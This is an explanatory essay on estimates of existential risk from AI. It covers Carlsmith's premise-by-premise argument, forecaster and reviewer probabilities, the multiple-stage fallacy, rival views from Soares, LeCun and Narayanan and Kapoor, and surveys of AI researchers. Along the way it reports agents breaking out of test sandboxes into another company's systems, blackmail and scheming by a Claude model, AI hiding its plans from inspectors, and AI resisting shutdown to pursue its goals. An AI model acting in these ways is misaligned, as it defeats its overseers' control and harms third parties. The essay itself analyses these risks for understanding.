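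Soares replied that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars' worth of harm without also being able to kill everyone, so a trillion-dollar disaster might never come as a warning. He also doubted that people would respond well to one. The coronavirus pandemic was a vastly expensive warning about biological risk, and he predicted that governments would still not ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He thought that governments that couldn't stop a handful of academics would hardly stop an industry with enormous amounts of money at stake.

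Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reaction against nuclear power after the much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He also told Soares that he was considering revising the premise, because if the world had already suffered a trillion-dollar AI failure, the chance of the rest following might be higher than his estimate of 40%.

The Hugging Face breach came long before any AI system did a trillion dollars of harm, which supports Carlsmith's expectation that small failures arrive first. The response to this warning is less encouraging. The July statement calls for the ability to slow AI development if necessary, but says the tools to coordinate this don't exist yet. The signatories disagreed even about whether to use such tools. The Decoder quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good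 but signed because a planned response would be better than a panicked one.

### Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe

Aschenbrenner gave the last premise a probability of only 50%, because AI systems that escape human control might have values only subtly different from ours, or even better ones. Carlsmith saw little reason to expect intelligence to bring good values. He argued that if you program an AI system to lose at chess, growing more intelligent won't make it see winning as objectively right. He thought sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right, especially if they are conscious, but he wanted people to choose that deliberately.

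This sixth premise is mostly a question of ethics, so no test result from 2025 or 2026 could settle it. But a person who accepts Carlsmith's first five figures and puts the sixth at 40% gets a total of 2.2% instead of 5.1%.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft, and Carlsmith published their comments and probabilities. Open Philanthropy later paid for a second round with superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records on short-range questions. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives their figures from May 2023. The table compares some of the results, and its last column gives each person's or group's probability for the whole question, which may differ from the product of their probabilities for the separate steps.

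| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
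| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The highest overall estimate is almost four million times the lowest. Because the range is so wide, the separate columns are more informative than the totals. For instance, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, with probabilities that multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for his. They were far more optimistic about the last three, for which their product is about a fiftieth of his. They thought that dangerous systems would probably be tempting to deploy, but that people would almost certainly stop the systems before it was too late.

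Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly in response. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future, and he saw no reason to defer to forecasters on the ethical question in the sixth premise.

Some of the estimates were low largely because the first premise was given a low probability, which recent progress has made harder to defend. If Aschenbrenner had treated that premise as certain and kept his other values, his product would have been 2%, four times as high. Wallace's total would have risen from about 2% to 17%, well above Carlsmith's. Much of their optimism was about powerful AI taking a long time to arrive, so their original totals don't show how safe they thought it would be.

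### Whether more steps mean a lower answer

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, uses this example to explain an error that Yudkowsky believes can make almost anything look improbable.

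The error has three parts. Forecasters don't adjust their probabilities for later steps enough when they imagine the earlier steps coming true. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer moderate probabilities, and multiplying several of these gives a small number. Soares suspected that this preference explained most of Carlsmith's result. A person who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%. Six steps at 50% give 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them.

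A small example shows how the first part works. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three steps and that there are two equally likely possibilities. If AI is hard to control, each step has a 90% chance. If it is easy to control, each has a 10% chance. Looked at separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of the two possibilities:

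(0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 36.5%

The first calculation is wrong because the steps are not independent. If the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the probability of the second rises to 82%. If the second also happens, the probability of the third is 89%. A forecaster who calls the numbers conditional but gives 50% for all three steps has not accounted for what the earlier steps imply about the later ones.

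Multiplication is still valid, because the probability that several things all happen is the first probability times each later one, given what came before. Carlsmith answered that some claims do have many parts, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Treating such a claim as a single step would hide how unlikely it is. He also compressed his own argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and still got about 5%. On Soares's theory, the answer should have gone up with fewer steps. Carlsmith acknowledged that this was a weak check, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

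A better test is to compare the product of people's step probabilities with their overall estimates. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' figures multiply to 0.2%, against an overall estimate of 1%, though part of that gap may come from multiplying group medians that no single forecaster held. Soares got 69% from six steps and 77% from three, and thought both too low. Breaking the question into steps does seem to lower the answer, usually by less than half. This bias is real but too small to explain the fifteenfold difference between Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates, so most of their disagreement has to be about AI.

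The method is still in use. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog recently listed five ways in which the world might escape a catastrophe from misaligned AI, from never building superintelligence to surviving an attack by it. He gave them chances of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, which leaves a 2.6% chance that all five fail. He knew about the multiple-stage objection and replied that he had estimated each chance on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms doubted this, because he also argued from general uncertainty about each step. A world in which both training and better alignment methods have failed is a particular and rather alarming one, and general uncertainty is a poor basis for judging it.

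The same method can also raise an estimate of the risk. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. Each answer seems optimistic, but multiplied together they imply a 63% chance that humanity dies. Soares gave an example in which survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. If the probabilities of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity's chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three, for instance by solving an easy problem quickly. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing many alternative routes to disaster, and slightly overestimating the probability of each, can also inflate the estimate.

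Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thought that Carlsmith's choice of question had biased his estimate downwards. Carlsmith asked how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, rather than how it might reach a position where catastrophe is very unlikely. His framing makes safety look like what happens if nothing goes wrong, rather than something people have to achieve.

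### Distributions instead of single values

Carlsmith's calculation uses one number for each premise, although he was very unsure of most of them. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting competition, replaces each number with a spread of values. It uses a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. They answered questions modelled on Carlsmith's premises, assuming that somebody invents artificial general intelligence. A computer then picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated the process 5,000 times.

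Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. The respondents' direct estimates of the same risk averaged 23.2%, another sign that splitting the estimate into steps lowers it slightly. However, about half of the 5,000 random products were below 3%, and around one in twenty was 50% or higher. Their geometric mean, a kind of average that very small values greatly reduce, was 1.6%.

The three-step example shows why this happens. Each step's probability is again either 10% or 90%, but a separate coin toss now determines each one.

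| Steps at 90% | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

The mean risk is 12.5%, but the risk is below that in seven cases out of eight and below 1% in half of them. The geometric mean is 2.7%. A single low probability makes the product small, and high probabilities for the other steps cannot make up for it because no probability can exceed 100%.

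In this example, people who don't know which of the four cases applies to their planet face a 12.5% chance of disaster, not 2.7%. If a thousand planets were spread across the cases in these proportions, about 125 would suffer a catastrophe. Nearly three quarters of those would belong to the most dangerous case, so a typical planet would be much safer than the 12.5% figure suggests. Similarly, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives no good reason to act on a probability of 1.6% instead of 18.7%. The author accepted that readers could dispute whether 1.6% would make fair betting odds, and preferred to emphasise the spread.

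The random draws also mix different people's answers, so the computer might combine one person's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about containing a rogue system, even if nobody holds both views. The author admitted that the method breaks down when the steps are correlated. In the three-step example, using a single coin toss for all three steps raises the mean risk to 36.5%. No planet has a risk close to that mean, since half have a risk of 72.9% and the other half have a risk of 0.1%.

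That division may matter more than the average to anyone deciding how much to spend on safety. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* recommends preparing separate plans for a dangerous world, where it could be worth giving up much of AI's economic benefit, and for a fairly safe one, where the precautions might resemble those against natural pandemics. It also recommends spending much more on finding out which world we live in. By its analysis, the most informative question is whether people could contain an AI system that had begun to seize power. Respondents put the chance of failing to contain it at 57% on average, and the self-described experts among them put it at 76%. The experts' higher answer to this question accounts for nearly all of the difference between their overall estimate and everyone else's. Carlsmith's fifth premise also concerns failure to contain AI, and he gave it 40% while the superforecasters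 gave it 5%.

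## The arguments for near-certain catastrophe and for negligible risk

An argument with four premises supports a 90% estimate only if each premise has about a 97% chance of being true, given the ones before it (0.974 × 0.974 × 0.974 × 0.974 = 0.90). Someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe therefore has to defend every premise. An estimate below 1% can rest on the weakest premise alone, if that premise is almost certainly false, or on two premises that each have just under a 10% chance of being true.

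### The argument that everyone would die

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Training does not let developers fix what an AI system ends up wanting.
2. Almost anything it might want conflicts with human survival.
3. A superintelligence would win the conflict.
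4. People would get no second attempt.

Soares is less certain than the title suggests. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, he calls the death of everyone on Earth "the most likely outcome". He told the Brazilian magazine Exame, in *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), that the title is like a warning that a bus is heading for a cliff. He said a tree might catch the bus on the way down, but the passengers should stop the bus before discussing the exact odds.

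Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. This estimate doesn't assume that anybody builds superintelligence. If, for illustration, he put the chance of extinction at 95% once superintelligence exists, an even chance of extinction within ten years would imply about a 53% chance that somebody builds it in that time (0.50 / 0.95). He places his hope mainly in governments. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and he told Exame that if the United States and China agreed to track these chips like nuclear material, they could stop everyone else.

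### What a superintelligence would want

Developers train a model by favouring outputs that score well rather than by writing aims into it, and many different aims could lead to the same scores. Soares told Exame that AI systems learn tendencies, and that training on hundreds of millions of hard problems encourages whatever helps solve them, including hoarding resources and cheating. The book compares this with evolution, which favoured people who had children but did not stop them from inventing birth control.

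The obvious objection to predictions of near-certain catastrophe is that today's models mostly do what people ask. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* considers a much harder case, in which developers tell AI agents to prevent a takeover and leave them free to do anything. The agents could take over themselves and replace humans with puppets that praise their work. The essay argues that even though nothing in the agents' training would have resembled this situation, it is at least plausible that ordinary training would be enough to make them follow the instruction as intended. It also points out that people still want children, despite birth control. In *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Shapira says that Turner, the former Google DeepMind researcher, believes technical alignment research is going better than expected.

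Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection on the book's website, in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They argue that a system that truly wants to help will usually act helpfully, but so will a system with stranger aims that happen to make helpfulness useful. Only unusual situations can reveal the difference, and in those they find worrying behaviour, such as blackmail and scheming by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. This is a reasonable test, but if later models behave well in unusual situations, confidence in the first premise should fall. The bad cases also show only that training sometimes fails, which doesn't justify the roughly 97% confidence in that premise that near-certainty needs.

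An AI with strange goals could kill people without being hostile to them. In a CNN story that Scripps News carried in September 2026, Soares said an escaped AI might have a goal that more computers would help it achieve. If it didn't care about people, it would cover the world with whatever served that goal until people could no longer live there.

One argument against near-certain catastrophe is that a superintelligence might care slightly about people, and that this might be enough to save them because sparing one planet would use very little of its resources. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that niceness isn't a single scale. They argue that a model that acts nicely 95% of the time may do so for reasons unrelated to wanting people to flourish, so its behavior doesn't show that it would leave humanity a share of the world.

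Others hope that AI would keep people because they are useful or interesting. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, plans to make its systems care about truth and curiosity, on the theory that humans produce truths and are interesting to study. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page on the book's website, asks whether an AI that cared about symmetry would look after people. Human bodies are fairly symmetrical, but crystals are more so and don't need feeding. The authors suspect that people start with an outcome they like and then invent a reason for the AI to want it, as they argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*

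This is a strong argument against the hope that people would be useful to AI, but a weaker one against the hope that AI would care about people, because a system that valued people for their own sake wouldn't compare them with more efficient alternatives. The second premise therefore depends heavily on the first. If training usually leaves some real concern for people, most of the resulting aims might be compatible with human survival.

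### How software could kill everyone

The most practical objection to the third premise is that killing eight billion people takes physical work. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that making a deadly virus is like building with Lego without instructions. The order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece ruins the result. If this were easy, he said, designing drugs would be easy too. He also said that anyone can find blueprints for chemical weapons online, yet the weapons are rare because laws and policing control the materials.

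Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a similar point about nuclear weapons. Nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet, so Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB drive.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that an AI system could use people for the physical steps. Scientists already ask chatbots which experiments to run, so a much cleverer system might trick one of them into making and releasing a virus. Stuxnet supports both his point and Khlaaf's, since the lack of an internet connection didn't protect Iran once someone plugged in the drive.

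Soares thinks AI might manage without human help by using automated laboratories, or robots that build power plants and factories for more robots. He considers the details unimportant because he thinks a self-improving AI could "start from almost nothing" and develop weapons nobody has imagined. Xing called such appeals to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving" and said legislation needs a chain of physical evidence.

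A weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will win without predicting the moves, so Soares doesn't have to say which weapon an AI would use. But unlike a chess player, an AI could be held back by slow experiments and scarce materials. Nobody knows how far greater intelligence could make up for these limits, and that uncertainty alone makes 97% a high figure for the third premise.

Xing's objection is strongest against extinction in the next few years. An AI that killed everyone today would lose the people who keep its power stations running, so it would have reason to wait for capable robots. Musk's company has repeatedly missed its own deadlines for those. The objection is much weaker against permanent loss of control, which doesn't require killing anyone. Accepting it therefore justifies lowering an estimate of extinction within ten years by much more than an estimate of eventual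 loss of control.

### Whether people would get a second attempt

Engineers usually learn from failures, but Soares told Exame that nobody will be left to learn from an AI's first successful attempt to destroy humanity. He said today's systems are safe because they would fail if they tried. He compared safety teams at AI companies to alchemists who install extractor fans, which make the laboratory safer but don't make the potion of immortality work.

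Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, expects people to have many chances to react before then. He told Shapira in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE* that something bad could happen without causing extinction, and people could then stop the AI. Shapira objected that he couldn't see anybody at the AI companies with a big red button. Korman answered that the warning could come from another company, and that if OpenAI could no longer stop its system, President Trump could order a drone strike.

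Lawfare's review of the book also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. If capabilities grow gradually, developers can practise on systems almost as strong as the first dangerous one, and may even use them to help with alignment, but lessons from weaker systems may be useless if capabilities jump. The fourth premise is obviously true of extinction itself, but it supports near-certainty only if people can learn little beforehand.

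### LeCun's case for negligible risk

LeCun argues that AI will not want to take over unless someone builds that desire into it. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) wrote that AI never had to evolve, so it lacks a survival instinct and the urge to dominate that comes with it. He has also observed that the smartest people are not usually the ones in charge. He attributes humans' urge to dominate to our evolution as a hierarchical social species, and notes that chimpanzees and baboons have it too.

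His other argument is about engineering. He proposes "objective-driven AI", which would be designed to take only actions that serve an objective people have given it, within fixed limits, according to Crest Africa. He compares the remaining risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation have made very safe. This argument doesn't depend on AI staying weak. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he thought human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, probably through designs other than current language models.

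The usual reply to his first argument is instrumental convergence. Todd explains in *Why AI won't do what we want by default* that it applies to survival as well as to power. Even an AI that only wanted to make scientific discoveries could make more of them if nobody switched it off.

LeCun said the agents in the Hugging Face breach were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). If so, they broke into another company's systems without any urge to dominate.

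He blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents, and called such incidents "totally preventable". He may be right, but OpenAI didn't prevent this one. He also said many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. This weakens his comparison with aviation, because a safe design protects people only if companies use it and build it well.

Fixing problems as they arise may also work less well for AI than for aircraft, because an AI system, unlike an aircraft, might learn to hide its faults from inspectors. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell* imagines a captor who clubs his captive for admitting to thoughts of escape, then declares that the problem has gone. A sensible captive would learn to keep quiet. Soares similarly fears that retraining may remove only the visible signs of an AI system's plans.

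Another reason for LeCun's calm is that he doesn't think current methods lead to human-like intelligence. He said so at Sciences Po in Paris in September, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). In Seoul a month later, he said that AI develops gradually in many fields, so no AI with superpowers can suddenly appear. He added that current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, according to 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). Those are large exceptions, because AI research consists mainly of mathematics and software.

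To reach his earlier figure of under 0.01% from the two main arguments, he would have to assume a 1% chance that AI seeks power and a 1% chance that engineers fail to contain it (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). The second assumption is hard to reconcile with his low opinion of the companies' security. His preferred design might be much safer, but the leading companies are building a different one.

### AI as normal technology

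The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they deny that greater capability automatically brings power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. In their view, AI is another tool that makes people more powerful, and an AI system gains power of its own mainly when people grant it.

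In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to adopt AI slowly. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to improve through practice because their mistakes could kill people.

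This delay would give people time to keep control. An AI system has to prove reliable in smaller tasks before anyone lets it make important decisions. For example, if a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before it could take over the world to make more. Organisations can also monitor AI systems, limit their access to what each task requires, and install mechanisms that stop them automatically when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and argue that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the inside of a model.

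Companies might skip these precautions to get ahead of their rivals, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with the example of self-driving cars, where the most careful company, Waymo, was also the most successful. Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media turned out differently, because it is hard to prove that a particular product caused a particular harm. Many uses of AI could have the same problem.

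The essay doesn't support a risk estimate below 1%, because Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability and reject such estimates on principle. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero. They set out to describe the median outcome, and someone could agree with them about that and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%.

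AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that adoption will be slow and that control without alignment is enough. The Hugging Face breach shows a weakness in the first claim. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the danger to come from deployed systems, but OpenAI's models broke out during an internal test. A dangerous system could start gathering power inside the company that made it, however slowly hospitals and factories adopt AI. However, security teams stopped the intrusion early, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

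### What would change each side's mind

Optimists and pessimists disagree most about the three questions below.

| Question | What should lower a pessimist's estimate | What should raise an optimist's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Will good behaviour last as AI gains power? | New models behave well when they believe they could seize control, and researchers who inspect them find no hidden aims | Models keep pursuing unintended goals after retraining, and get better at hiding it |
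| Will capabilities jump suddenly? | AI does most AI research, but each new model is only slightly stronger than the last | AI research by AI compresses years of progress into weeks |
| Can AI gain power without people granting it? | Very capable systems stay within their permitted access for years | A system acquires money, computers or laboratory work, and people struggle to take them back |

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI did do better, they would have less reason to believe that people with AI tools can keep up with AI.

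Soares's argument is harder to test, because it implies that AI will do no lasting harm until it is strong enough to win. Khlaaf told CNN that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they resemble religious ones. Soares's first premise can still be tested in the unusual situations that he and Yudkowsky chose as evidence.

The events of 2026 have barely changed the main authors' positions. LeCun said in October that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Soares sees the year's breakouts from test environments as signs of what he has long predicted. Turner's estimate rose from 25% in August to one in three in October, although the two figures may not refer to exactly the same outcome.

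In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI's role in AI research would probably grow gradually, and saw no need to look beyond that. Narayanan has since made an exception more explicit. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defends their framework, but only "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will study the prospects of such self-improvement, among other things. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. The employees who signed the July statement believe that their companies are close to automating AI research, so Narayanan's exception may soon matter.

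## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Unlike most AI researchers, people who publish a p(doom) have usually thought about the danger from AI for years, and many of them campaign about it.

### The AI Impacts surveys

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. In the best-known question from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for that outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%. Of the respondents, 48% gave it at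 least a 10% chance and 25% gave it no chance.

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published at six conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. The median probability respondents gave to the worst outcome was still 5%, as in 2016, but the mean had fallen to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% had fallen from 48% to 38%. If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, still quotes the older figure of 48%.

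The fall is weak evidence that researchers had become less worried. In both years, AI Impacts also asked some respondents directly about extinction, and the mean answer to the broadest version of that question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. Adding new conferences doesn't explain the fall. The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample.

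### Three versions of the extinction question

In 2023 each respondent got one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. All three were about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the stated cause and in whether they had a time limit.

| Version | Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers | Gave at least 10% |
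|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points | 47% |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points | 51% |
| 100-year | "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points | 41% |

The mean answer was slightly lower for the 100-year version than for the broad one, as it should be. But answers were higher for the control version than for the broad one, which is inconsistent. The broad version covers any human extinction caused by AI advances. That includes extinction from losing control of an advanced AI system and other cases, such as a war fought with weapons that AI designed for human generals. The probability of the broad version therefore can't be lower than that of the control version.

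Each researcher saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. But random assignment should produce groups with nearly the same opinions, so the wording must have affected the answers unless the groups differed by chance.

The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. AI Impacts suggested that the difference could be noise, since only about 150 people had answered each version, or could come from the representativeness heuristic. This is the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture, and it can make a detailed story seem likelier than a vague one. The 2023 results make noise a poor explanation. Given the size of the 2023 groups and the spread of their answers, chance alone would produce a gap of 3.2 points or more between the two means less than once in a hundred surveys.

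Respondents who got the broad version had to think of ways AI might end humanity, whereas the control version named one. If they overlooked that danger, the broad answers are too low. But the control answers may instead be too high, because naming a vivid danger made it seem more likely. The survey can't show which explanation is right. In either case, many respondents probably had no settled probability in mind and came up with one when they read the question.

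The effect is smaller than the medians suggest. Just over half of respondents to the control version gave 10% or more, so the median was 10%. Just under half of respondents to the broad version did, and the median was 5%. The median for the control version was thus double that for the broad version, although the shares giving at least 10% differed by only four percentage points. For the 100-year version, that share was six points lower than for the broad version, but the median was also 5%.

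The answers to the five-outcome question are similarly puzzling. It asked respondents to assume that machines would surpass people at every task, which should make catastrophe more likely, or at least no less likely. Yet the mean for the worst outcome was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the broad extinction question, which did not include that assumption. Some respondents may not regard disempowerment as "extremely bad". The format may also have lowered the answers, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

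The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do all tasks better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about all occupations. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

The most extreme example of answers changing with the way a question is asked comes from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, who asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. Some of the graduates first read examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who got the ordinary question. This account comes from AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October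 2025 by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys.

This raises the possibility that AI researchers who write 5% mean a far smaller risk. Grace doubts it, because someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and have probably come across other small risks, give similar or somewhat higher numbers. Her arguments make it likely that respondents meant 5% when they wrote it, but don't show that they would have written the same number after reading about lightning.

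### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Suppose eleven researchers give these answers:

0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 80%

The median is the sixth answer, 5%. The mean is 163 / 11 = 14.8%, and almost half of the 163 comes from the one person who said 80%. If she had said 30%, the mean would have been 10.3% and the median would still have been 5%. If one of the two people who said 5% had instead said 10%, the median would have doubled to 10%, but the mean would have risen only to 15.3%.

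The real answers are spread out in much the same way. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) lines up every respondent's answers to the five-outcome question from 2022. To Grace, the most notable change since 2016 was a new group of respondents who thought the worst outcome very likely.

A journalist can use the same survey answers to report that AI researchers put the risk at 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean). The median better describes a typical researcher. If someone thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right, the mean is the better basis for their decisions, but it depends heavily on a minority with very high estimates, and so on whether those people answered carefully.

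Medians can't be combined into a single forecast. In 2022 the medians for the five outcomes were 10%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, which add up to 60%, although each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%.

### The researchers who didn't answer

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey. A commenter on Grace's forum post about the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had been less likely to open the survey.

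Differences in response rates could greatly skew the results. Suppose that 31% of the researchers who would give a probability of at least 10% on the broad extinction question responded, but only 10% of the others did. The overall response rate would still be 15%, and 47% of respondents would still give at least 10%, but only 23% of all the researchers contacted would hold that view.

AI Impacts took several steps to prevent such a bias. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders to people who hadn't replied. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions about extinction. The response rate was also much higher than the 4% in O'Donovan and colleagues' larger survey of AI researchers.

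Some researchers refused to take part because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who had declined why they did so. Of the twelve who answered, two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common this is.

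Grace's best evidence against a large selection bias comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Fear of AI probably did not draw them to the survey, yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Only about 10% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest, so a small group of worried activists is unlikely to have produced the median.

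However, this evidence also makes the median less convincing as an expert judgement. People who had discussed the subject a few times at most gave the same typical answer as everyone else. They may have chosen 5% because it seems reasonable for something unlikely but not absurd.

The 48% from 2022 is less reliable than the later figures. Of the 738 people who started that year's survey, 73% finished it and 559 answered the five-outcome question. If everyone who didn't answer that question would have given the worst outcome less than a 10% chance, the share of all 738 giving it at least 10% would be 36%.

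### Other surveys of researchers

Grace and colleagues compare their results with several other surveys. In 2019, 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML answered a similar five-outcome question, and their median estimate for the worst outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguistics researchers, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, though respondents were only about 5% of the researchers the survey aimed to reach. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where AI would end up, and 17% were pessimistic. These results are compatible with those from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

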